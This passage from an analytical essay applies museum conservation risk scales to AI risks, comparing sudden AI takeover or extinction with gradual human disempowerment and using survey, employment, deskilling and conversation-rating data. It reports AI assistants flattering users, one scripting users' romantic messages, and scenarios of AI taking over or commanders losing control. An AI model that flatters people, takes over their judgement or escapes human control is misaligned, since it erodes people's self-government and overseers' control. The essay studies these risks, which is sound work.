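He also concludes that most work on gradual harms can wait, because these harms become easier to understand as they develop and people will have better AI to help them respond. An AI takeover, however, may leave no time to respond once the danger is obvious.

Davidson himself offers one of the better replies. Customers may prefer assistants that flatter them, and companies may stop selling candid ones whose warnings make the companies look bad. Critics commenting on his essay added that leaders already ignore good advice, and that rivals who see the danger may still fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. A leader might even knowingly let AI take over later in return for a century of wealth and power.

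*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that a corporation's AI systems can share information and pursue a single plan, whereas millions of personal assistants serve people with different aims. Ordinary citizens could therefore lose influence relative to corporations even as their own assistants improved.

Honest advisers would make an unnoticed loss of control much less likely, but people who notice a trend can't always reverse it. Waiting makes sense only if the harm is still reversible when it becomes clear. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return from the deaths that might follow, and quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years and extinction only after ten to twenty. Kulveit and colleagues quote another researcher, Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually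 cede control to advanced AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that chance falling between 2030 and 2040. These are personal judgements and differ greatly from Davidson's. But if either is roughly right, "gradual" means years rather than generations, and waiting for clear evidence could use up most of the time available. *Gradual disempowerment*, an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing a career, calls the problem potentially very important but says it is unclear what anyone could do about it.

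### When separate harms combine

In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, separate social harms weaken society until a cyberattack brings it down. This requires only that each harm damage a part of society that other parts rely on, even if AI doesn't replace human workers and people don't lose influence in general. Assessors who accept this account should track both the size of each harm and how well societies recover from small shocks.

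Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedback that makes matters worse, when people also notice what is happening to them, argue about it, organise and resist. A scenario in which society moves towards disaster with no serious opposition leaves out much of what sociologists and historians know about new technology. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

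Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expect competition to defeat resistance, since firms and countries that hold back will fall behind those that don't. This reply is strong when one firm or country acts alone but weaker when the leading countries act together, and Kulveit's team themselves recommend international coordination.

Jedlička doesn't conclude that the danger is small. The expectation of very powerful AI could alone provoke a political conflict that changes society abruptly before any such system exists, just as a bank can fail because enough people expect it to and withdraw their money. Resistance might therefore stop a gradual harm or replace it with a sudden one, so an assessor can't simply extend the present trend for thirty years.

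### What researchers have measured

Researchers published measurements of AI's effects in 2025 and 2026. For each harmful effect, we can ask how fast it is growing, how widespread it is, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it will level off.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This figure measures the size of the gap, not how fast it grew. If the gap had opened evenly since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it would have grown by about five percentage points a year, but a gap that opened quickly and then stopped growing would give the same figure.

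Comparing employment in two groups of jobs can also exaggerate the loss of work. Suppose 100 young people work in jobs exposed to AI and 100 work in other jobs. If ten move from the first group to the second, the exposed group becomes 18% smaller than the other (90 against 110), although everyone still has a job.

The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees. That fits the American result if firms are keeping their staff and hiring fewer beginners. In Canada, however, the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to the news site Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen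 in jobs with little exposure to AI, so at least part of the Canadian decline must have some other cause.

Much of this damage is reversible, because most people who miss out on one job eventually find another. It would be harder to reverse if firms stopped training beginners, because today's beginners would otherwise become the experts of the 2040s. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which firms and students who expect AI to take over a task invest less in learning it, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

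Evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study covered about 1,400 examinations, so the true drop could plausibly be anything from two to ten percentage points. Because the study was not randomised, a change in patients or workload may also have contributed to the drop. The comparison also does not show whether the doctors would recover their skill after a few months without AI.

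Losing a skill doesn't always reduce a person's control over their life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of navigating by the stars, which hardly anyone needs now that we have satellite navigation. They studied the loss of something closer to independent judgement. They used software that protects users' privacy to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI system made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, make their moral judgements for them, or take over decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values.

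The most common severe category was potential for false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some users asked for complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, and Claude told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. The ratings mostly measure the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. But some users came back to say they regretted sending messages that didn't sound like them.

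A rate per conversation doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has 200 conversations a year and one in 1,000 is severe. If the severe conversations are spread at random, about 18% of users have at least one in a year. If they are concentrated so that each affected user has 50, only 0.4% of users are affected, though far more deeply. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could not follow a person over time.

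Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but a change in who was sending feedback could also explain the rise. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. A company that trains its systems on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse, which is the pattern Christiano described. Some users may also want someone else to decide for them.

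| | Young people's jobs | Doctors' unaided skill | Users' own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast? | A 19% gap; yearly rate unclear | A drop of 6 points within months | Severe potential in under 1 in 1,000 conversations |
| How many people? | Those aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs | Doctors at four centres | Unknown |
| Reversible? | Mostly, if firms keep training beginners | Perhaps, with practice | Often, but not once a user has acted |
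| Levelling off or speeding up? | Unclear | Unknown | Apparently rising, for uncertain reasons |

The last row has the fewest measurements, but it matters most for the long run. The measurements in the table show that some of the smaller losses described in the theories can be observed, but none comes close to showing that humanity is losing control of its future.

### Subtracting the benefits

Each of these losses comes with a benefit. Suppose doctors who use AI find growths in an extra 5 of every 100 patients when it works, but miss growths in an extra 6 of every 100 when it fails. If it works 95% of the time, the gain is 4.75 patients per 100 and the loss is 0.3. An assessor who recorded only the doctors' lost skill would call this a harm, although patients are much better off overall.

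Davidson applies this reasoning to decisions in general, arguing that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that well-aligned AI might govern better, and that refusing to hand over control could therefore be a grave mistake. This is a serious argument against counting every decision delegated to AI as a loss, but it depends on the AI being aligned and on people being able to take the decision back if it turns out not to be.

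Benefits can also go to different people from those who bear the losses. For example, everyone might get cheaper services while some 23-year-olds can't find a first job. It is also unclear how much extra income would make up for losing any say over the future, an exchange that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will make without realising it. Assessors should therefore list gains and losses separately before subtracting one from the other.

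### Steady loss and loss towards a threshold

Suppose a country has 1,000 doctors who can work without AI, and 20 of them lose that ability each year. If each loss harms only that doctor's own patients, the total harm grows in proportion to the number of doctors affected. After ten years, 200 doctors have lost the ability, and the harm is ten times what it was after one year. If only 10 doctors lost it each year, the harm would be half as large.

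Suppose that the AI service breaks down for a few days every year, and that hospitals can manage as long as more than 700 doctors can work without it. For fourteen years, the breakdowns cause no serious trouble. In the fifteenth, the number of such doctors falls to 700 and emergency care fails. The yearly loss of skill is the same as before, but an assessor who looked only ten years ahead would record no harm. Halving the rate of loss would postpone the failure to the thirtieth year. The museum label follows the same pattern, because its ink fades harmlessly for decades before it becomes illegible.

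The date also depends on whether the loss of skill speeds up or slows down:

| Yearly change in the number of doctors losing the skill | Total after 3 years | When only 700 are left |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% a year | 54 | Never; the total approaches 200 |
| Stays the same | 60 | Year 15 |
| Rises by 10% a year | 66 | Year 10 |

After three years, neighbouring rows differ by only six doctors in 1,000, which a survey could easily miss, even though one path leads to a failure within a decade and another never does.

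A favourable trend can also mislead. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise for most of the transition but collapse before automation is complete, so someone using them as a warning sign would be falsely reassured.

Crossing a threshold isn't enough to make a harm existential, since the country in the example could retrain its doctors. An assessor therefore needs evidence about two things, how close the threshold is and whether people could come back from the other side. (Accumulated damage may also make a sudden disaster more likely with no sharp threshold at all.)

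Nobody has quantified the threshold at which slow AI harms become catastrophic for society as a whole. Kasirzadeh suggests drawing on risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and continual monitoring, but leaves setting a value to others. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points among their open research questions.

### Harms without a usable measure

The largest claimed harm, the loss of human influence over the future, is among the hardest to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence, but intend it only as shorthand. The scale doesn't show how influence is distributed, so a score of 0.5 could describe a country where everyone has lost half their influence or one where half the people have lost all of it.

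Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking several quantities, including AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of popular films, articles and songs that people still create. They also suggest tracking the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether citizens can understand them. These measures would be useful, but it is hard to infer from them how much influence people have lost. Laws can become complicated for reasons unrelated to AI, and an AI system may make the same decisions its owner would have made. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need a way to distinguish AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces them.

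Military control has the same problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders could lose control in steps so small that they don't notice until they have given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of the harm first, and suggests that studies following the same systems for years might then detect it early. Without such studies, the first clear sign might come when military leaders give an order and nothing happens, as in the scenario Christiano imagines.

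Researchers also have no usable measure of how separate harms worsen one another, although Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on this interaction. A survey can record falling trust in the news, and a statistics office can count lost jobs. But to learn whether unemployed people become easier to deceive, and whether deceived voters then choose worse economic policies, researchers would have to follow the same communities through several shocks.

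Christiano's problem also applies to any measure that institutions adopt. If a government requires a human signature on every important decision, it can report 100% human approval while its officials sign whatever the AI recommends. It would learn more by counting how often officials reject a recommendation and checking whether their decision is carried out.

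## What does the heritage scale show when AI estimates are put into it?

Before scoring any AI risk, an assessor has to choose which asset to protect. A museum's mandate largely settles this choice, but nothing comparable settles it for AI. The scores below are illustrative, even where one of the inputs is a published estimate.

### Choosing what to protect

The asset could be the welfare and self-government of people over the next 30 years, or the value of the whole long-term future. Choosing one over the other can reverse a ranking even if the probabilities stay the same.

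Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years. Suppose also that AI will gradually weaken people's position at work and in politics, removing a tenth of the value from 30% of the asset over the same period. People would then repair the damage. On the 30-year asset, extinction has a magnitude of risk (MR) of 11.5 and the gradual loss has an MR of 12, so the gradual loss is three times as large a risk.

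If the long-term future consists of 3,000 years of equal value, extinction still destroys everything, so its score stays at 11.5. The gradual loss affects only 30 of those years, or 1% of the asset, so its score falls by two points to 10. Extinction is now the larger risk by a factor of 33. Each tenfold increase in the length of the future takes another point off the score of any harm that people later repair. If people never repaired the gradual loss, it would lower the value of every later year too, and its score would return to 12. An assessor who cares mainly about the long-term future therefore most needs to know whether a gradual harm is permanent.

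The choice of asset also determines which harms can receive a meaningful score. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 kinds of risk, including harm to AI systems themselves. None of the ten areas of harm on their severity scale directly covered AI systems, and the experts found this risk hard to rate. The researchers left it out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant.

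The remaining examples use the 30-year asset.

### The base case and its break-even point

Start with a 10% chance of losing everything within 30 years, and the same gradual loss as before.

| | Sudden catastrophe | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | One event in 300 years (30 ÷ 0.1): 2.5 | 30 years: 3.5 |
| B | Total loss: 5 | 10% of value: 4 |
| C | Whole asset: 5 | 30% of the asset: 4.5 |
| MR | 12.5 | 12 |
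| Expected loss per year | 0.33% of the asset | 0.1% of the asset |

The risk from the catastrophe is a little over three times as large as the risk from the gradual process. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1% instead of 10%, its MR falls to 11.5 and the gradual process ranks higher. The two risks are equal when the chance is 3%, because the gradual process removes 10% of 30%, or 3%, of the asset in the same 30 years. Whenever a catastrophe would destroy the whole asset and both risks cover the same period, the break-even chance equals the share of the asset that the gradual process would remove.

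These scores measure what would be missing at the end of the 30 years. An assessor could instead add up the welfare lost in each year. A catastrophe would then count about half as much on average, since it could happen early or late in the period. A steadily growing loss would also count half as much, so the order would stay the same.

A 3% chance in 30 years is about 0.1% a year, or a frequency score of 2. The median forecasts from superforecasters, the AI experts in the same tournament and surveyed AI researchers all score lower, at 0.7, 1.6 and 1.7. The researchers' mean forecast scores higher, at 2.2, as does the imagined pessimist's, at 3. The catastrophe therefore ranks below the gradual loss if the assessor uses the researchers' median, but above it if the assessor uses their mean, which is the right average for an expected loss.

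The base case assumes a higher chance of catastrophe than any of these group forecasts, though the forecasts predate much of the recent progress in AI. Its figure for gradual loss is no better established. If the affected part of the asset lost 3% of its value instead of 10%, the break-even chance would be about 1%. If it lost 30%, the break-even chance would be 9%.

### More risks, with published inputs

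The survey by Saeri and colleagues gives frequencies for other risks. In three rounds in late 2025, experts divided 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm it might cause within five years, assuming that governments and companies took no new measures specific to AI. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. For weapons and cyberattacks, the experts gave an average 21% chance of reaching that level (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%).

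That is one disaster in about 24 years, which gives an A of 3.6. A million deaths are 0.012% of a world population of 8.2 billion. If everyone counts equally and nobody else is harmed, B is 5, C is 1.1 and the MR is 9.7. The experts lowered the chance to 12% when they assumed that governments and organisations would take cost-effective precautions. This reduces the MR by about a quarter of a point.

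Some of the experts may have been thinking of financial losses rather than deaths. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to one powerful model would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, so attacks could pass the $100 billion mark within two years without killing anyone. Scoring that outcome requires deciding how much money is equivalent to a life.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has a scale that could supply a rate for converting money into deaths. It defines six levels of severity by the number of deaths and translates them into money and social disruption. The lowest level ends at about 20 deaths and includes a $20 million theft. If both figures mark the top of that level, one death is equivalent to about $1 million, and $100 billion is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. Combining 100,000 deaths with the lower end of the experts' interval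 gives a low estimate of 8.6. Combining an average of ten million deaths with the upper end gives a high estimate of 10.8.

The severity scale in the expert survey implies other exchange rates. Its "severe" level ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death, while its "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. They didn't intend to put a price on a death, but an assessor who treated the death and dollar thresholds as equivalent would adopt these prices without noticing.

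Intangible harms make this problem much worse. The experts gave an 18% chance (interval 12.1% to 24.8%) of catastrophic harm from AI concentrating power in a few hands. The scale's descriptions of a catastrophe included global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. If that is as bad as a million deaths, the MR is 9.6. Saeri and colleagues suggest that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths, which would make the MR 11.6. If it meant losing all self-government, and self-government were worth 30% of the asset, the MR would be 13. The same survey answer can therefore give expected losses that differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

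### A harm that people later reverse

Conservators designed their scale for permanent damage. If an assessor counts only what is missing after 30 years, a wave of unemployment that ends in year 25 scores nothing, even though people lived through it. But a harm that grows steadily for 15 years and then shrinks steadily to nothing by year 30 adds up to the same total over the period as a loss that builds steadily to the same peak in year 30. The assessor can therefore score the harm at its peak and keep the A score for 30 years.

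Brynjolfsson's team found a 19% employment gap for young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI. Suppose a gap of this size opens worldwide, people starting careers in such jobs make up 2% of the population, and those shut out of work lose 20% of their welfare and self-government. At its peak, the harm would then affect 0.38% of the asset (19% of 2%). The scores are 3.5 for A, 4.3 for B and 2.6 for C, which add up to an MR of 10.4.

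How long such a harm lasts depends on how people respond. The Canadian Conservation Institute advises assessors to score the probable response along with the damage. In its example, a museum displays one of 10,000 equally valuable objects near its entrance, where light or vandals ruin it within ten years. If the museum keeps replacing the object, it loses ten in a century, for an MR of 10. If it stops after the first loss, the MR is 9. Similarly, if governments and employers acted early enough to cut the damage from unemployment to a tenth, its score would fall to 9.4. As a high estimate, if the gap affects a group making up 10% of the population and those shut out lose 30%, the score is 11.3.

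| Risk | Low MR | Central MR | High MR | Central expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden catastrophe | 10.7 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 0.33% |
| Lasting gradual loss | 11.0 | 12.0 | 12.7 | 0.1% |
| Lock-in through concentrated power | 9.5 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 0.044% |
| Young people shut out of work, later reversed | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 0.0025% |
| Weapons or cyberattack disaster | 8.6 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 0.0005% |

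The range for the catastrophe runs from the median superforecaster's estimate to the imagined pessimist's. For the lasting gradual loss, the low estimate is a 3% loss across a tenth of the asset, and the high one is a 30% loss across half of it. The ranges of the top three risks overlap so much that any of them could be the largest. The only two risks whose ranges don't overlap are the lasting gradual loss and the weapons disaster.

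### Who would divide society's value pie?

Museums have a written mandate, countable objects and curators whose job includes judging what those objects are worth. Society has no agreed mandate, and self-government can't be counted in items. The pie can be divided into kinds of value instead, as it is for a historic building, but someone still has to decide how large each slice is.

One way is to ask the public. For *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of three countries. Each respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies varied randomly in six features, and the researchers used the ratings to calculate how much weight respondents gave each feature.

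| Feature | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Public health insurance | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| Doubling one's own income | 25% | 15% | 24% |
| Doubling the country's average income | 12% | 3% | 2% |
| Effort matters more than connections | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Less inequality | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |

By another of their measures, the average respondent's own income would have to roughly triple to make up for losing free elections. National differences in the weight given to elections hardly matter on a logarithmic scale, because raising that weight from 36% to 52% adds only 0.15 points to a C score.

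These weights depend on the features the researchers offered. If they had offered a tripling of one's own income instead of a doubling, and its effect had grown in proportion, the weight of elections in Brazil would have fallen from 42% to 34%. The survey gives no weights for survival or access to the truth because neither was on the list. The researchers also compared having elections with not having them, whereas a gradual harm might weaken elections a little each year.

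Averages also hide disagreement. Roughly a fifth of respondents gave free elections a negative weight, though usually a small one. A value pie has no negative slices, so it can't represent people who would see the loss of elections as a slight gain. A museum could settle this kind of disagreement by majority vote, but that is harder to justify when the outcome affects children, future generations and people in countries that nobody surveyed.

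Governments already assess such different harms side by side. *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands* (Pruyt and Wijnmalen, 2010) describes a multi-criteria approach that the Dutch government approved in 2007. According to RIVM, the country's public health institute, the criteria in the analysts' guidelines include deaths, costs, long-term damage to nature and violations of the democratic constitutional system. But a list of criteria doesn't show how many deaths are as bad as a rigged election. The mathematical model in *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) doesn't settle this either, because it defines AI risk as expected harm but users must specify how to measure harm in each field.

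When groups can't agree on how to divide the pie, an assessor can calculate the ranking separately with each group's version. In the base case, no division puts the gradual loss first. The catastrophe has a 10% chance of destroying every slice, while the gradual process takes 10% of the slices it affects, so the two risks would be equal only if the gradual process affected every slice.

With a 1% chance of catastrophe, the gradual loss ranks first if the affected slices make up more than 10% of the pie. If democracy were the only slice affected, the gradual loss would rank first under the average weights in all three countries, but someone who gave democracy 5% would put the catastrophe first. The Canadian Conservation Institute recommends looking for stable rankings, like the one in the base case, before arguing about the slices, and then finding out which slices change the ranking.

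The Institute also lets people revise their value judgements to change a ranking that feels wrong, provided they accept what the revision implies. For example, someone who accepts the 10% chance of catastrophe but is sure that the gradual loss is worse must believe that the gradual loss would remove more than a tenth of everything people value within 30 years.

### How many lost careers are as bad as one death?

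The central scores in the register put lost careers above a disaster that kills a million people every 24 years. This follows from the assumption that being shut out of work reduces a person's welfare and self-government by 20%, which implies that five such losses are as bad as one death. Many people would reject that equivalence, though a 20% loss may sound reasonable. The museum method is useful here because it states the assumption as an equivalence judgement. If people would accept 1,000 interrupted careers to prevent one death, B is 2 instead of 4.3 and the MR falls to 8.1, well below the disaster's.

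The scale works less well for self-government. Suppose an assessor asks how many people could let AI make most of their important decisions before that would be as bad as one death. Someone who expects good advice might answer that no number would be, because delegating is a benefit, while someone who worries about democracy might answer that the harm from each person delegating depends on how many others do. A few people who delegate their political judgement hardly affect an election, but a whole electorate that does so may no longer govern itself. Conservators can multiply the damage to one browned sheet by 10,000 because the browning of one sheet makes no difference to the others, but damage to public trust or shared knowledge can't be scaled up from one person in the same way.

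Using countries as the items helps a little. People can at least discuss how much self-government ten countries would have to lose before that was as bad as one country losing all of it. But if every country declined at once, no free country would be left to shelter dissidents or help the others recover. The value of having such countries is an ensemble value, like that of a complete dinner service, and comparing ten countries with one leaves it out.

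The method fails completely for humanity as a whole, because there is only one humanity. An assessor could instead ask people what chance of extinction would be as bad as a particular partial loss. In the base case, the two risks are equal if the answer is 3%. But people's answers would reflect how they feel about gambling as well as how much they value what they might lose.

Trading harms between people also raises a moral question of consent that doesn't arise with prints. A curator may accept slight damage to 100 prints to save one, because the museum is responsible for all of them. Workers who lose their jobs so that others are safer can reasonably ask who agreed to the exchange.

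Saeri and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when writing their severity scale. They asked how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. They tested the scale on six experts and adjusted its thresholds, but think a proper answer would need a separate study. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for standard scales covering deaths, property damage and economic disruption. Such scales would make assessments easier to compare, but agreeing on which types of harm to measure wouldn't make the harms listed at each severity level equally bad.

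### Values with no common measure

Philosophers have a more fundamental explanation for why these comparisons fail. Isaiah Berlin argued that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often *incommensurable*, meaning that no common measure can rank them, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies his view to AI. On this view, there is no correct way to slice the value pie, so any set of weights is arbitrary.

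Surveys can't easily refute this. As *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out, a person's choices rarely show whether they consider two options equal, are unsure which is better, or think the options can't be compared. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects to surveys that force people to state a preference between things they may find incomparable. The objection applies to the democracy survey, which made respondents choose one society from each pair. Rating the societies from 0 to 10 also presupposes a single scale. The 42% weight for elections in Brazil may therefore be partly due to how the question was asked.

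Some researchers avoid exact exchange rates. *AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks harms by severity without measuring how much worse one is than another. Such a ranking is enough to establish that death is worse than unemployment, but not to compare a 1% chance of death with certain unemployment, which is the kind of comparison needed to weigh a rare catastrophe against a slow loss.

Another option is to refuse to trade some values against others. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the values at stake in 1,126 incidents involving generative AI into 12 categories and three layers, the lowest of which contains "non-negotiable" safety boundaries. The layers were built to test what AI systems produce, and firm boundaries make sense for that purpose. In a budget, however, all the money would go to protecting the non-negotiable value. If that value were life, even a tiny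 chance of one death would outrank any loss of liberty.

The usual reply to Berlin's argument is that every budget already implies a trade-off. The Canadian Conservation Institute gives this reply to conservators who find equivalence judgements unreal, pointing out that any decision affecting risks to a collection is a choice between the futures being compared. The foundation with ten million dollars for AI safety also makes such a choice when it decides how to spend the money.

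This is a good reason to write the trade-offs down, but it doesn't show that a common measure exists, since a foundation can split its money arbitrarily or in a way that contradicts last year's decision. People also can't infer a foundation's values directly from its budget, because a funder may care more about extinction and still pay for document authentication if it expects the money to achieve more there. The slices of a value pie are best understood as decisions that someone can be held responsible for, rather than as discoveries.

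Someone who agrees with Berlin can still use part of the register, because the base-case ranking holds for every possible pie, as long as it makes sense to speak of losing a tenth of one value, such as liberty. Berlin's argument applies most strongly to comparisons between partial losses, such as less political freedom and more unemployment.

### One cause in several rows

An assessor who adds up the rows of a register can count the same loss twice. In the expert survey, the estimated chance of catastrophic harm was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both headings. The estimate for competition between developers was 16.6%, but competition does much of its damage by leading companies to release unsafe systems, and that damage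 may also be counted under other headings.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were unrelated and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in that time. If they were mostly the same few disasters described in different ways, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer it.

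The illustrative register has a similar problem because two of its rows, lasting gradual loss and lock-in through concentrated power, both include the loss of people's say in politics. Their central estimates add up to 0.144% of the asset a year, but if the gradual loss already includes everything that lock-in would destroy, the correct total is 0.1%. The forecasts behind the catastrophe range can also overlap with both rows.

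Losses from harms with the same cause can be added together if the losses are different. Suppose a race between companies has a 10% chance of getting out of hand, and that if it does, it causes blackouts that destroy 1% of the asset and unemployment that destroys another 1%. The expected loss is 0.1% from each, or 0.2% in all, even though the two harms always occur together. The total is wrong only when two rows include the same blackout or the same lost job.

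An assessor can avoid counting a loss twice by defining each row by the loss it describes and assigning every loss to one row. The boundaries between rows will be partly a matter of convention. Banerjee and Raju divide the risk from an AI system among its data, hardware and models, but state that these sources aren't causally independent, so their method has to allocate the effects of interactions somehow. Similarly, when a visitor soils and tears a costume, conservators may record the damage under either vandalism or pollutants, as long as they record it only once.

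The assessor should still record shared causes, because they matter when choosing a remedy. The Canadian Conservation Institute suggests that, among risks of similar size, those with a common cause can take priority. A measure that restrained the race between AI companies would reduce the risk of both the blackouts and the unemployment.

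## Is a small chance of losing everything as bad as a certain small loss?

At the break-even point in the AI base case, a 3% chance of losing everything within 30 years counts as equal to a process certain to remove 3% of everything. Many people would feel differently about the two. The gamble could leave them with nothing, while the process is certain to leave them with 97%.

The Canadian Conservation Institute acknowledges in its manual that managers may have a "gut feeling" that a 5% chance of losing the whole asset differs from a certain 5% loss. It assumes the two are equivalent anyway, but wants reports to distinguish chances from certainties. A figure in the manual compares three attitudes to a museum with an even chance of burning down in the next 75 years. Someone who goes by expected loss considers this as bad as a certain loss of half the museum's value. A risk-averse person considers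 it as bad as a certain 75% loss, and a risk-seeking person considers it as bad as a certain 25% loss.

### Many museums, one civilisation

The best practical argument for equivalence is that the Institute advises thousands of museums. Suppose 1,000 museums of equal value each have a 5% chance of burning down, and the fires are unrelated. Each museum will lose everything or nothing, but the country will very probably lose between 36 and 64 museums, or about 5% of its heritage. If every museum accepted a certain 8% loss to avoid its 5% chance of fire, the country would lose 8% instead. A national adviser therefore has good reason to recommend comparing risks by expected loss, even to curators who would rather not gamble.

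This pooling works only if the adviser cares about the total and the disasters are mostly unrelated. A war could burn hundreds of museums at once. Insurance also pools risks, but the Institute points out that it is based on the assumption that people can replace what they lose, and heritage usually can't be replaced.

Pooling does not work for human extinction, because there is only one civilisation and no other can share the loss. Humanity can't spread the risk over time either, because there is no recovering from the first loss. If it faces a 5% chance of destruction in each of 20 periods, it has a 36% chance of surviving them all. If it instead loses 5% of whatever remains in each period, it ends up with 36% of what it had. The expected losses are equal, but only the steady losses lead to a predictable result.

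Someone can still defend equivalence without pooling. If total loss is especially bad, an assessor can include that when estimating how bad each outcome is. On this view, the arguments for treating total loss as special should affect only those estimates, and giving total loss extra weight because it is a gamble would count the same concern twice.

### Killing 99% and killing everyone

In the best-known of these arguments, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" (*Reasons and Persons*). The Prindle Institute (2022) describes a later study in which most participants answered a version of the question as Parfit had predicted.

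Parfit's reason is that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors of the war that kills 99% of people took 1,000 years to rebuild, humanity would lose about a millionth of its possible future, while extinction would eliminate all of it. Rendall quotes a similar estimate, that extinction would be "something like a million times worse".

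Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree, because they want the greatest possible sum of happiness. He also expected agreement from people who care little about that sum but value science, art and progress towards a just world, because the highest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries.

The argument depends on the survivors recovering. If the remaining 1% died out or never rebuilt, the two wars would be almost equally bad. The argument also assumes that the long future would be good on balance, and that its absence would be a loss even though nobody would be there to miss it. Some moral principles conflict with that last assumption. One is that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one, which implies that people would do nothing wrong if they all chose to have no children. Parfit (2017) calls such principles deeply mistaken, given what our successors could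 achieve in the next million or billion years. That reply will persuade people who already regard missing achievements as a loss. Someone who counts only people now alive will still think the second war is worse, but only because it also kills the remaining 1%.

Even if Parfit is right, a 3% chance of losing the long future could be exactly as bad as a certain loss of 3% of it. His argument is about which losses amount to 3% of the future, and a permanent 3% loss is still 3% however long the future is.

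Irreversibility matters for a related reason. According to the Canadian Conservation Institute, many museums start managing risk only after something has gone wrong. A museum that loses 3% of its collection can learn from the loss and use what remains to repair the damage, but after extinction nobody would be left to do either. If a 3% loss has an even chance of being fully repaired, the expected lasting loss is 1.5%, which is as bad as a 1.5% chance of extinction. This reduction depends entirely on the chance of repair, so it doesn't apply if the gradual loss ends in lock-in. An assessor who has already lowered a gradual harm's score to allow for repair shouldn't do so again.

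### When the worst cases dominate the average

The economist Martin Weitzman found conditions under which extreme disasters overwhelm everything else in a calculation. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. The answer depends on how poor the future might be, because an extra unit is worth more to poor people than to rich ones:

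price today = β × average of C^(−η)

Here C is future consumption as a multiple of today's, β reflects how much less people value later consumption, and η measures their aversion to risk. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value for η, so halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

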